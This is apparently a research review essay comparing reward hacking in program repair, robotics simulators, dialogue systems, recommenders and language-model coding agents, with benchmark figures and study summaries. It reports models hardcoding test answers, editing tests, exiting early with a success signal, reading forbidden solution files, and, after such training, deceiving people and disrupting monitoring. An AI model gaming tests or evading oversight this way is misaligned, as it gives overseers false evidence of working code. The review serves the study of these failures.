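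Smith and colleagues explicitly borrowed the design from machine learning. They called the first set training data and the second held-out data, and described a patch that passed only the first as "overfitting". They found that GenProg and RSRepair (which they call TrpAutoRepair, its earlier name) often broke behaviour that the first set did not cover. When a program already passed most tests, the systems were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Test suites that covered more of the program led to better patches, and the instructor's tests guided the search better than the machine-generated ones. Trimming patches to their essential edits, which earlier work had recommended, did not reduce overfitting.

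The students overfitted too, and the repair systems did no worse than they did. The course system hid the tests and told students only how many they had passed. That count was apparently enough to lead them to write for the tests rather than the assignment, and a model in training receives the same kind of count. The exercises were for beginners, with reference solutions of at most 24 lines, so the details of the results may not carry over to large programs.

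### The remedies and their costs

Program repair researchers began to report correct patches separately from plausible ones, usually after reading the patches, and built tools to help sort them. Wu and colleagues collect the results.

| Check | Incorrect patches caught | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests that compare a patch with the developers' fix | 274 of 381 | Six false alarms among 257 patches labelled correct |
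| PATCH-SIM, which compares how the program runs before and after the patch | 62 of 110 | Rejected 16 of 194 fixes by human developers |
| Opad, which looks for crashes and memory errors | 321 of 427 | Led to only one more correct repair when built into a repair system |
| Review by 35 professional developers, five to a patch | – | All five agreed on 118 of 189 patches |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because each team tested a different collection of patches. Comparing patches with developers' fixes on random tests also showed that ten patches were wrong, though earlier researchers had read them carefully and labelled them correct.

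A stricter check can also lose good repairs. In a comparison across ten repair systems, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases with neither filter, 127 with PATCH-SIM and 185 with the newer PRISM. Long and Rinard found in 2016 that incorrect plausible patches outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a system that searches a larger space and stops at the first patch to pass may end up with fewer correct repairs. They were describing over-optimisation of a test suite, six years before Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in reward models.

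Several of these methods need the developers' own fix for comparison, which exists for old bugs but not for new ones. Companies can build training tasks for coding models from old bugs, so these methods would suit a training run better than the everyday repair work they were designed for.

### The same failure in coding models

By early 2025, language models had begun to cheat on tests in ways that GenProg's developers would have recognised. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints extracts from OpenAI models' reasoning during training, which OpenAI researchers published in March 2025. In these extracts, the models plan to make a verification step always report success, and to skip the real work in a case where the tests would not detect the omission. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues,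 2026) recounts Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values needed to pass a test, or edited the test files, instead of writing a general solution.

In June 2025 METR reported that several leading models exploited flaws in its evaluations. OpenAI's o3 did so in 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Asking a model not to do this had little effect. In a METR table that Rogero reproduces, the rate was 80 percent with or without "Please do not cheat" added to the original instructions. It was 70 percent when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95 percent when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The figures are consistent with 20 attempts per prompt, in which case the fall from 80 to 70 percent is a difference of two attempts. The table is good evidence that none of these requests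 solved the problem, but it is too weak to show which request works best.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the behaviour to misalignment, on the grounds that the models know users do not want it and cheat anyway. It also reports that, on a small set of real software tasks, an AI agent often wrote code that passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Qi and colleagues had found the same gap ten years earlier, and it can arise without any intention to cheat.

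METR did not train these models, so its results cannot show which rewards taught them to cheat. In a late 2025 Anthropic study, Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers examined training directly. They gave models information about possible exploits, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that the researchers knew to be exploitable. The models learned to exploit the environments and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. They deceived people, reasoned about harmful goals, tried to disrupt monitoring, and sabotaged research on AI safety. According to Rogero, later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

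The most effective remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still exploits them, but the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear, perhaps because the model no longer learns to represent itself as a rule-breaker.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model it could pass by storing the expected answers or by ending the program with a signal of success before any test had run. In runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so almost every time by the end. Its scores on a set of misbehaviour tests, such as whether it would frame a colleague for a financial offence,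 rose as the exploits appeared, but did not rise in runs where it never learned them. With inoculation prompts, the scores stayed close to those of the models that had never cheated. This remedy is less well established than the problem, because another team that tried to replicate Anthropic's study found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare a model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable and useful. One of the documents retells the CoastRunners boat story. The model then described reward hacking favorably, but after learning to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

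In both experiments the researchers told the models how to cheat, so the results show what can happen once a model learns to exploit tests, but not how often models discover exploits on their own. The spread to other behaviour has no counterpart in program repair, because GenProg only writes patches. Reading about GenProg would not have prepared Anthropic for this result.

### Benchmarks with built-in exploits

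People who look for cheating in a model's output have to read long transcripts or ask another model to read them, and both people and models make mistakes. In 2026 Roth and co-workers at Tel Aviv University and elsewhere planted exploits that a program can detect. The first version used text games such as Wordle, and Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) then applied the method to programming in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They took 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and put a folder with the solution and the tests among the files the agent could see. A monitor recorded every access to the folder. They ran five agents on every task under five sets of instructions.

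When the instructions contained no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.9 percent but raised it for Gemini to 59.8 percent. When the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, but Gemini still did in 16.3 percent of tasks. Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but does not know the loopholes in advance. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks.

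The figures from runs without a warning are the weakest evidence of cheating. The researchers write that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. A programmer who found such a folder in a project might well open it too. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the solution, said so in its final message, and offered to redo the work without it. The results under an explicit ban are stronger evidence because those agents had been told not to look.

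Two earlier benchmarks are closer to the program repair studies. ImpossibleBench changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions, so every passing solution is plausible but incorrect by construction. EvilGenie uses ordinary programming problems and checks solutions partly with held-out tests. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on both, the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2 percent of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A single "reward hacking rate" for a model therefore means very little without a description of the opportunities the model had to cheat.

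### What a pass on SWE-bench is worth

SWE-bench, published in 2023, is a widely used test of coding models. Each task gives a model the code of a real Python project and a bug report or request from that project. The benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen. SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 tasks, followed in 2024 after OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove unsuitable tasks.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 plausible patches that three leading systems had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang, Pradel and Liu also ran the projects' other tests, 68 patches failed. They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and another fails. They used it to compare each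 patch with the developers' fix and found a difference in 260 cases.

A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and left 51 undecided because the original report did not specify the behaviour in question. At the same rate, about 74 of the 260 would be incorrect. Another 23 patches had failed the projects' tests without showing up in PatchDiff, which brings the total to 97, or 11 percent of the 877. The three systems' reported solve rate averaged 58.5 percent, so about 6.4 percentage points of that came from incorrect patches. The abstract gives 6.2 points, which is the figure other papers quote.

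The estimate rests on a small sample and a cautious rule. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 18 points. Wu and colleagues report a later project, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 20 percent. But some of the new tests were too strict. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team had found tests in 53 of the 500 tasks that required incidental details of the developers' fix. A stricter benchmark can thus reject a good solution, just as PATCH-SIM rejected some developers' own repairs.

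These numbers reflect weak measurement more than exploitation. The three systems never saw the tests, so most of their wrong patches were probably ordinary mistakes that the tests failed to catch. Weak tests become a reward problem when a company trains a model on similar tasks, because training rewards each wrong patch that passes and makes similar patches more likely.

For *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, first posted in June 2025, Martinez and Franch (2026) studied 178 entries based on 80 approaches, most of them from companies. Teams with roots in software engineering often checked their patches by hand and reported how many were correct, but Martinez and Franch saw no such checks in the papers written for an AI audience. They add that some submitters, particularly in industry, "may not be fully aware" of the problems with judging patches by tests alone. They inferred this from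 what the submitters published and did not interview them. A company might know about the problem and see no reason to lower its own score. Matias Martinez had already encountered the problem in 2015, when he and other co-workers found that only 11 of 84 plausible patches for a set of Java bugs were correct.

### Do a search program and a trained model fail for the same reason?

One could object that GenProg has little to teach about language models. It edits code at random, so it finds deletions, which are the easiest way to pass the tests. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human code and can usually write a sensible fix. The error rates support this view. GenProg had plausible patches for 18 bugs and a correct patch for only 2 of them, whereas roughly nine in ten plausible patches from the three systems that Wang and colleagues studied may be correct. These systems' patches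 also go wrong in different ways from GenProg's. Of the 77 that Wang and colleagues inspected, 21 differed from the developers' fix because they changed something extra, and only 4 because they left something out.

Unlike GenProg, models can also form a representation of the grader. In research that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 information about what users wanted and what the grader would reward, and tested it where the two conflicted. As training went on, o3 increasingly chose what the grader would reward.

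The exploits are still very similar. GenProg's test scripts accepted any program that ended with a signal of success, and Llama learned to end programs early with the same signal. GenProg deleted the files that held the correct answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests. Unintentional errors can also be similar. In one SWE-bench task, a mathematics program had a faulty check for imaginary coordinates that rejected valid points in a certain mode. The model's patch turned the check off in that mode, so the program passed the tests but accepted invalid points. Like most of GenProg's plausible patches, it passed by removing behaviour that the tests did not cover.

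An experiment in Wu and colleagues' audit separates the effect of the tests from that of training. Without retraining the models, researchers had them write fixes for 449 tasks and then revise the fixes until they passed tests that another program had generated.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that passed the generated tests | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
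| Passed the generated tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25%) | 71 (36%) |

Revision gave each model a net gain of 22 passes. Of these, 14 were wrong and 8 were right for Claude, while 13 were wrong and 9 were right for GPT-4o. The passes added by ordinary search against an incomplete test suite were therefore mostly false successes, as GenProg's had been, although the models' first attempts were much better than GenProg's patches.

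Program repair systems and language models do come up with bad patches in different ways, as the objection says, but in both cases a bad patch succeeds because it earns the reward. Stronger tests, held-out tests and a judge that the program cannot tamper with all act on the reward, so they apply to both. They should work better on language models, which can often write the correct fix once the false one is no longer rewarded, whereas GenProg found no fix. However, the spread of misbehaviour after training needs remedies that program repair never had to develop.

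### Who cites the 2015 studies

Software engineers who study coding agents know the older work well. Wang and colleagues, Martinez and Franch, and Wu and colleagues all cite both Qi and colleagues and Smith and colleagues. Michael Pradel, who co-wrote the SWE-bench study, published an overview of program repair with Le Goues in 2019. But Wang and colleagues warn against applying the old conclusions directly, because the early repair systems could use the tests used to judge them, while systems on SWE-bench cannot.

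The papers on benchmarks with planted exploits cite neither study. All 19 references in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* date from 2025 or 2026. The 49 references in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* go back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and include the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, but none come from program repair before language models. Rogero also leaves out the repair literature, despite discussing work as far afield as a 2018 study of software that detected pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray.

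At least one machine learning paper is an exception. *EXECCRITIC* (2026), by Tao, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two universities, cites both 2015 studies to explain why an agent should not write the tests for its own patch. Tao and colleagues train one agent to write tests and another to repair the code, and the repair agent cannot change the tests. With untrained agents, the tests lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 61.2 to 57.3 percent. After training, the pair solved 72.6 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for the trained repair agent alone. The lesson of the 2015 studies shaped this design, or at least fits it closely. Yet Tao and colleagues treat SWE-bench's own tests as the final measure of whether a patch is correct.

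The stories about GenProg spread more widely than the measurements. Lehman and colleagues had included the stories in their collection by 2018, and AI safety researchers learned of them through that collection and Krakovna's list. Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2020 post based on that list, is also the third author of Anthropic's 2025 study, so Anthropic's researchers almost certainly knew that a program could cheat on its tests.

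For training, any delay was therefore probably short, because verifiable rewards became widespread only in early 2025 and OpenAI published its account of test gaming that March. Developers also knew the main remedy, held-out tests, which Smith and colleagues had taken from machine learning. Anthropic used such tests to look for cheating in its own models. The evidence that the lessons arrived late is stronger for evaluation. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests, eight years after Qi and colleagues had shown how misleading that could be. A first analysis of its weak tests followed in October 2024, and the PatchDiff study in March 2025. A manual check of a few hundred patches, already routine in program repair by 2023, could have revealed the problem at the start.

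## Flawed simulators, from robotics to training environments for language models

A test suite is only one part of a training environment. The rest determines what a model can see, what its actions do, and how people or other programs respond. Any of these can differ from the setting in which the model will work. Roboticists know this problem well because they often train robots in simulation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that deep reinforcement learning can need millions of attempts. On a physical robot, that could take thousands of hours, and random exploration can be dangerous. But simulators leave out effects such as wear, loose gears and bending parts, so behaviour that works in simulation may fail on the robot. Roboticists call this difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

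Many failures caused by flawed simulators are not reward exploitation, in which the high score itself depends on the simulator's error. For example, a robot that learns to walk on a simulated floor with slightly too much friction and then slips on a real one has learned from a poor model of the world.

Optimisation is very good at finding errors in a simulator. Suppose one random design in 10,000 triggers a bug that doubles its score. A programmer who tries 50 designs by hand has about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing the bug. An evolutionary search that scores 100,000 designs will trigger it about ten times, then breed from those ten designs because they scored highest.

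### Two bugs and a table

Lehman and colleagues give an example from Nick Cheney's work on soft robots, simulated creatures built from flexible cells. To save computing time, the simulator used many small time steps for large creatures and a few big ones for small creatures. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back up, which gave the creatures free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum creature size and changed the time-step calculation.

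In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that hold the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, just as a counter with a maximum of 65,535 would record 65,536 as 0. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so the worst possible landings received perfect scores.

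Feldt concluded from the failure that evolution could be used to look for bugs in software. Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers counted this work as an early example of search-based software engineering. In this case, a lesson about faulty simulators reached another field, but as a way to test programs rather than as a warning about rewards.

A third case involved no obvious error in the physics. In 2018 a user of OpenAI's simulated robot arm reported that the arm, trained to slide a block to a target position on a table, had moved the table instead, which put the block in the right place. The designers had presumably assumed that the table would stay still, but the score did not depend on whether it did.

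DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming describes a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The post argues that the underlying problem in such cases is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. Every simulator assumes that some details can be left out, and a policy can score well by breaking one of those assumptions. On this view, the sliding table and the overflowing number are the same kind of failure, and a simulator without programming errors could still be exploited.

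### Noise at the right level

An early remedy for flawed simulators was to add random noise to them. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using a small two-wheeled robot called the Khepera. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot. The networks had to either move around without hitting obstacles or approach a lamp. They ran each task with no noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. After five runs of each kind, they transferred the evolved networks to the robot and scored, out of ten, how good the behaviour was in simulation and how closely it matched reality.

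| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were subjective, and with five runs in each group, one odd result can noticeably shift the average. The individual failures are more convincing because their causes are visible. One network that evolved without noise steered the simulated robot around the room by turning it exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course, and it hit objects because the network did not respond to anything on one side.

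Too much noise also created an exploit. A network in the double-noise group used two light sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit, and their readings were too low to drive the wheels forward together. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings enough to move the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The network scored 7 out of 10 for quality in simulation and 2 for its match with reality.

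Researchers were already adding noise to simulators before 1995. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* cites a 1990 study by Schultz and co-workers on how best to add it. The paper also favours a hybrid approach that begins in simulation and finishes on the physical robot. Jakobi and colleagues mention an experiment of this kind in which controllers transferred badly at first but became robust after a few more generations in the real world. In 1997 Jakobi proposed minimal simulations, which model only the features a task needs and vary everything else randomly.

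### Domain randomisation

Noise blurs a single simulated world, whereas domain randomisation trains a system on many different ones. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, ξ)],

where ξ stands for one setting of the simulator, such as its friction, lighting and delays, J is the total reward the policy earns under that setting, and E is the average over all the settings used in training. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual order of work. Engineers first calibrate the simulator against the physical system and then randomise around the calibrated values, so that the range of simulated worlds covers the real one.

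Randomising a simulator's settings can remove an exploit. Suppose honest behaviour earns 6 points under every setting, while an exploit earns 10 under a quarter of the settings and nothing under the rest. In a single simulator where the exploit works, it beats honest behaviour by 10 points to 6. Over all the settings, it averages only 2.5. But if the bug is in code that every version shares, as an overflow error might be, the exploit still averages 10 and randomisation doesn't stop it.

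Roboticists often combine domain randomisation with policies that have a memory, because these policies can adapt to the world they find themselves in. This also means they can learn to use an exploit only when it works. In the example, a policy that could tell when the exploit works without losing points would use it a quarter of the time and behave honestly otherwise. It would average 7 points, more than an honest policy. Ofria's self-copying programs, which hid their speed only in the test environment, had a similar advantage.

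Tobin and colleagues trained a network to find objects on a table, not to choose actions. For every training image they changed the textures, the lights, the camera position and the number of irrelevant objects. They did not try to make the images realistic, and they gave many surfaces random colours or chequered patterns. They reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. The network, trained only on simulated images, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors and conventional motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

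The same experiments help to explain which variations matter. Leaving random noise out of the images made almost no difference. Leaving out the irrelevant objects raised the average error on cluttered scenes from 1.8 centimetres to 7.2, and using fewer than 1,000 different textures made the results much worse. Variation helped only when it affected features that would differ in the real scenes.

None of the 54 references in Tobin and colleagues' paper is to the work of Jakobi and colleagues. The paper acknowledges that others had already trained controllers on varied simulators, but the examples it cites date from 2015 onwards. It also uses the phrase "reality gap", which Jakobi's team had put in a title 22 years earlier. Evolutionary robotics and robot learning with deep networks are closely related fields, yet even between them, vocabulary seems to have spread further than citations. It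 is hard to estimate how much the missing references mattered in practice, because the 1995 experiments used a handful of simple sensors and Jakobi's team doubted that the approach would extend to more complex ones.

### When the robot's judge is a network

Randomising the simulated world does not fix an error in the reward. Such errors became a common concern in robotics when researchers started to use success classifiers, networks that estimate the probability that a task is done from a camera image or other observation. The user supplies examples of success, such as pictures of a block in the right place, and the classifier's estimate becomes the reward.

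Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warned that an agent can exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a reward written by hand. The simplest way to train one is to compare successes with situations that a robot reaches by moving at random. A trained policy reaches very different situations, and the classifier may wrongly accept some of them. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

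1. Run the current policy and collect the situations it reaches.
2. Retrain the classifier to tell the user's examples of success from these situations, all of which count as failures.
3. Train the policy on the new classifier's scores, then start again.

Counting everything the policy does as failure sounds self-defeating, since some of its attempts will eventually succeed. The reason it can work is that real successes also appear among the user's examples. Given equal numbers from each group, an ideal classifier rates a situation at

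p / (p + q),

where p is the share of the user's examples that look like this and q is the share of the policy's own situations that do. If an exploited situation makes up 20 percent of the policy's behaviour and 1 percent of the examples, its rating falls to about 5 percent. A real success that makes up 20 percent of both keeps a rating of 50 percent. The exploit therefore loses its reward as the policy uses it more.

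In three simulated tasks, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a reward based on the simulator's record of success. The table gives each method's average final distance from the goal over five trials, using the version that rewards staying at the goal throughout.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True record of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
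| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a place 3 metres away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE even beat the true record in the two harder tasks, probably because its scores rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal, whereas the true record gives no reward until the robot arrives. The fixed classifier left the ant close to where it started. This clearly shows that the classifier was a bad reward, but it is less clear evidence of exploitation, because the table does not show whether the ant earned high scores while it failed.

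A year later, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) used labels from a person instead of assuming that every situation was a failure. At regular intervals, the algorithm selects the situation that the classifier rates highest, has a person label it as a success or failure, and retrains the classifier with that label. If the policy has found an exploit, the algorithm is likely to select it for labeling early.

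This is the same principle as collecting fresh labels during training, which Christiano and colleagues had recommended for learned rewards in 2017. Fu and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but not the 2017 paper. Ibarz and colleagues were studying frozen reward models in Atari games in the same year as Fu and colleagues' work, so two groups within reinforcement learning arrived at similar remedies at almost the same time. Language model developers had the Atari remedy before they needed the robotics one.

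### Simulated callers

Dialogue researchers had a reality gap too, but their flawed simulators imitated people. A telephone service that gives flight information has to decide when to ask another question, when to confirm what the caller said and when to look up an answer. Around 2000, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert used reinforcement learning to train a system to make these decisions. Training took far more conversations than they could hold with real callers, so they used a simulated user, a simple statistical model that produced replies.

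A simulated caller might answer every question and never lose patience. A policy trained with it could ask for the same date four times with little penalty, whereas a real caller would hang up. In 2005 Jost Schatzmann and colleagues at Cambridge found that a policy trained with a crude simulated user could do well when tested with the same one, yet fail with a more sophisticated one. They questioned the common practice of training and testing with the same simulator, and tried comparing policies on recorded conversations with real people instead.

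Their result resembles the overfitting that Smith and colleagues found in program repair ten years later, but it is weaker evidence of exploitation in the strict sense. A policy may fail with a new simulated user because it learned to exploit the old one, or because it never learned to handle the new one's replies.

### A judge overwhelmed by code

Developers now train language models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software. The training environment may be a copy of real software filled with invented data. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes such an environment built at Meta. It imitates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shop, which the agent operates through 101 tools. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios. In one, the user asks which city most of their friends live in. In another, the user asks the agent to order a cab if nobody has replied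 to a message after three minutes.

A program called the verifier decides whether the agent has succeeded. It ignores actions that only read information and compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list that human annotators prepared. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. Where wording can vary, a language model judges whether the agent's text is equivalent to the annotators'.

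Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit an early version of it. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the agent has only one action to get right, its final message to the user, so success depends heavily on how the judge assesses that text. The agent began to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In the published example, the message is supposed to name the contact with whom the user has the most events, but it has a long series of nested conditions in place of the name. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no useful answer.

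The fix was an additional style check that applies to all tasks and does not depend on the right answer. Froger and colleagues report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. They do not say how many runs they did or how long they trained, so the claim is hard to assess. A policy trained longer might find a message that satisfies both checks.

The verifier's accuracy figures leave the same question open. On 450 runs labelled by hand, it agreed with the labels 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the runs it accepted were real successes. For a simpler verifier, in which a language model judged the whole run at once, only 53 percent of accepted runs were real successes. The runs came from various models working on the benchmark, with no mention of training against the verifier. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models had also been accurate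 on familiar play before new agents found their errors. High precision on ordinary runs is a good reason to trust the verifier's benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence that the verifier would be reliable as a training reward.

Froger and colleagues tried to find the verifier's errors beforehand by altering correct sequences of actions, sometimes in ways that should change its verdict and sometimes in ways that should not, and checking how it responded. They acknowledge that these tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

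### Randomised apps

Gaia2 also includes something close to domain randomisation. In its "noise" scenarios, tools fail at random, their descriptions change, and irrelevant events such as spam emails arrive while the agent works. On a smaller set of scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2 percent without noise, 35.0 percent with low noise, 23.8 percent with the default level and 8.1 percent with high noise. The small rise with low noise is probably due to chance.

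These figures measure how well a finished model handles disruption, not whether training with disruption would make a model more reliable, which was the question in robotics. Such training would almost certainly not have prevented the exploit, because the faulty judge was the same in every scenario, as was the bug in shared code.

The environment has other reality gaps too. Messages may carry times that conflict with the user's calendar. In tasks with several turns, the verifier normally checks each turn and lets the scenario continue only if the agent has done everything correctly. This saves computing time, but an agent trained this way would get little practice at recovering from an uncorrected mistake after the user has replied, as it will sometimes have to do with real users.

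### Answers left in the environment

Sometimes the reward and the tools both work as intended, but the environment contains too much information. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Networks with almost no connections did very well, even though they ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to treat each object as the opposite of the last one. The shortcut disappeared when the researchers randomised the order.

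A similar leak was discovered in SWE-bench in 2025. Each project's Git history, the record of changes to its code, still included changes made after the bug was reported, so an agent could list them and read the developers' own fix. The obvious repair is to delete the later history before the agent starts.

Consulting a project's history is good practice in ordinary programming. It becomes a shortcut here only because the task is set in the past, so the history can include the fix. The leak could inflate a benchmark score without any intention to cheat, and in training it would reward a habit that is useless on new bugs, whose fixes do not yet exist. The finding proves that the answers were within reach, but not that published scores were much too high, since an agent still had to look for them.

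### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Reward exploitation works the same way in robots and language models. Designers build a substitute for the world, and a search finds behaviour that scores well only because of the substitute's flaws, revealing an assumption the designers had not noticed making. The advice to vary the environment, test outside it and retrain the judge on the policy's current behaviour applies to both.

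The main difference is that deployment exposes this kind of exploitation more slowly and less reliably in language models than in robots. The robot that jittered in front of the lamp failed as soon as Jakobi's team switched it on, and no robot can use a simulator's free energy in the laboratory. A language model agent uses much the same commands in a simulated email app as in a real one, so it may move from one to the other without any visible failure. If training has taught it to write messages that satisfy a careless judge, it can go on writing them to people, some of whom may be just as careless.

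A coding environment can contain the real project and run the real compiler, while a physics simulator can only approximate the real world. Much of the robotics work on the reality gap concerns friction, motors and cameras, so it doesn't apply directly to coding environments. In Gaia2, the agent exploited the judge rather than the simulated phone's mechanics. The closest precedent in robotics is therefore the success classifier rather than domain randomisation.

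### Thin evidence of transfer

In their abstract, Froger and colleagues write of closing the "sim2real" gap, using the roboticists' abbreviation for moving from simulation to reality. They cite none of the robotics work on the subject and none of the dialogue research from the 2000s on simulated users. They do cite τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, so simulated users have returned in a new form. This is only one paper's reference list, so it is very weak evidence about the whole field.

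People also carried the idea between fields. Tobin and colleagues did most of their work at OpenAI. Of that group, Alex Ray later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Wojciech Zaremba co-wrote the company's 2021 study of language models trained on code. OpenAI, at least, had staff who knew from experience how simulators mislead.

Gaia2 is weak evidence that the lessons reached language models late. Its developers found the exploit in their own training runs and fixed it in the next experiments, so older papers could have saved them little time. The SWE-bench leak lasted longer, from the benchmark's release in 2023 until 2025. The story of the alternating food and poison had been in print since 2018, but nobody would have known from a general warning about unintended patterns to look in the Git history.

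## User approval as a reward, from recommender systems to chat models

A recommender system decides which videos, products or news stories to show each visitor. It can learn from the real people it serves, unlike a robot trained in simulation. Its reward is some sign of their approval, such as a click, a rating or the time they spend watching. Approval is only a proxy for what is good for them, and the system has unusual influence over it because people can click only on what the system shows them.

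### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a news app shows 100 stories a day to one reader, who likes sport and politics equally and clicks on about half the stories on each. On the first day, the app shows 50 stories on each subject and, by chance, the reader clicks on 26 about sport and 24 about politics. From then on, the app divides the 100 stories in proportion to the square of each subject's clicks the day before, which favours whichever subject got more clicks.

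| Day | Places for sport | Places for politics | Clicks on sport | Clicks on politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| 2 | 54 | 46 | 27 | 23 |
| 3 | 58 | 42 | 29 | 21 |
| 4 | 65 | 35 | 33 | 17 |
| 5 | 78 | 22 | 39 | 11 |
| 6 | 93 | 7 | 46 | 4 |

By the sixth day, the clicks look like those of someone who cares about little except sport, although the reader's tastes never changed. A lead of two clicks has grown to 42 because each day's data depend on the previous day's choices.

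Bias correction can remedy this by dividing each subject's click count by its share of places. On day 5 this gives 39 / 0.78 = 50 for sport and 11 / 0.22 = 50 for politics, so the false preference disappears. The correction fails once a subject gets no places, because there are no clicks to correct. Randomised exposure, which fills a few places by lottery, prevents that.

### What a click measures

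Clicks also depend on where an item appears. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an eye-tracking study of Cornell University students who used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

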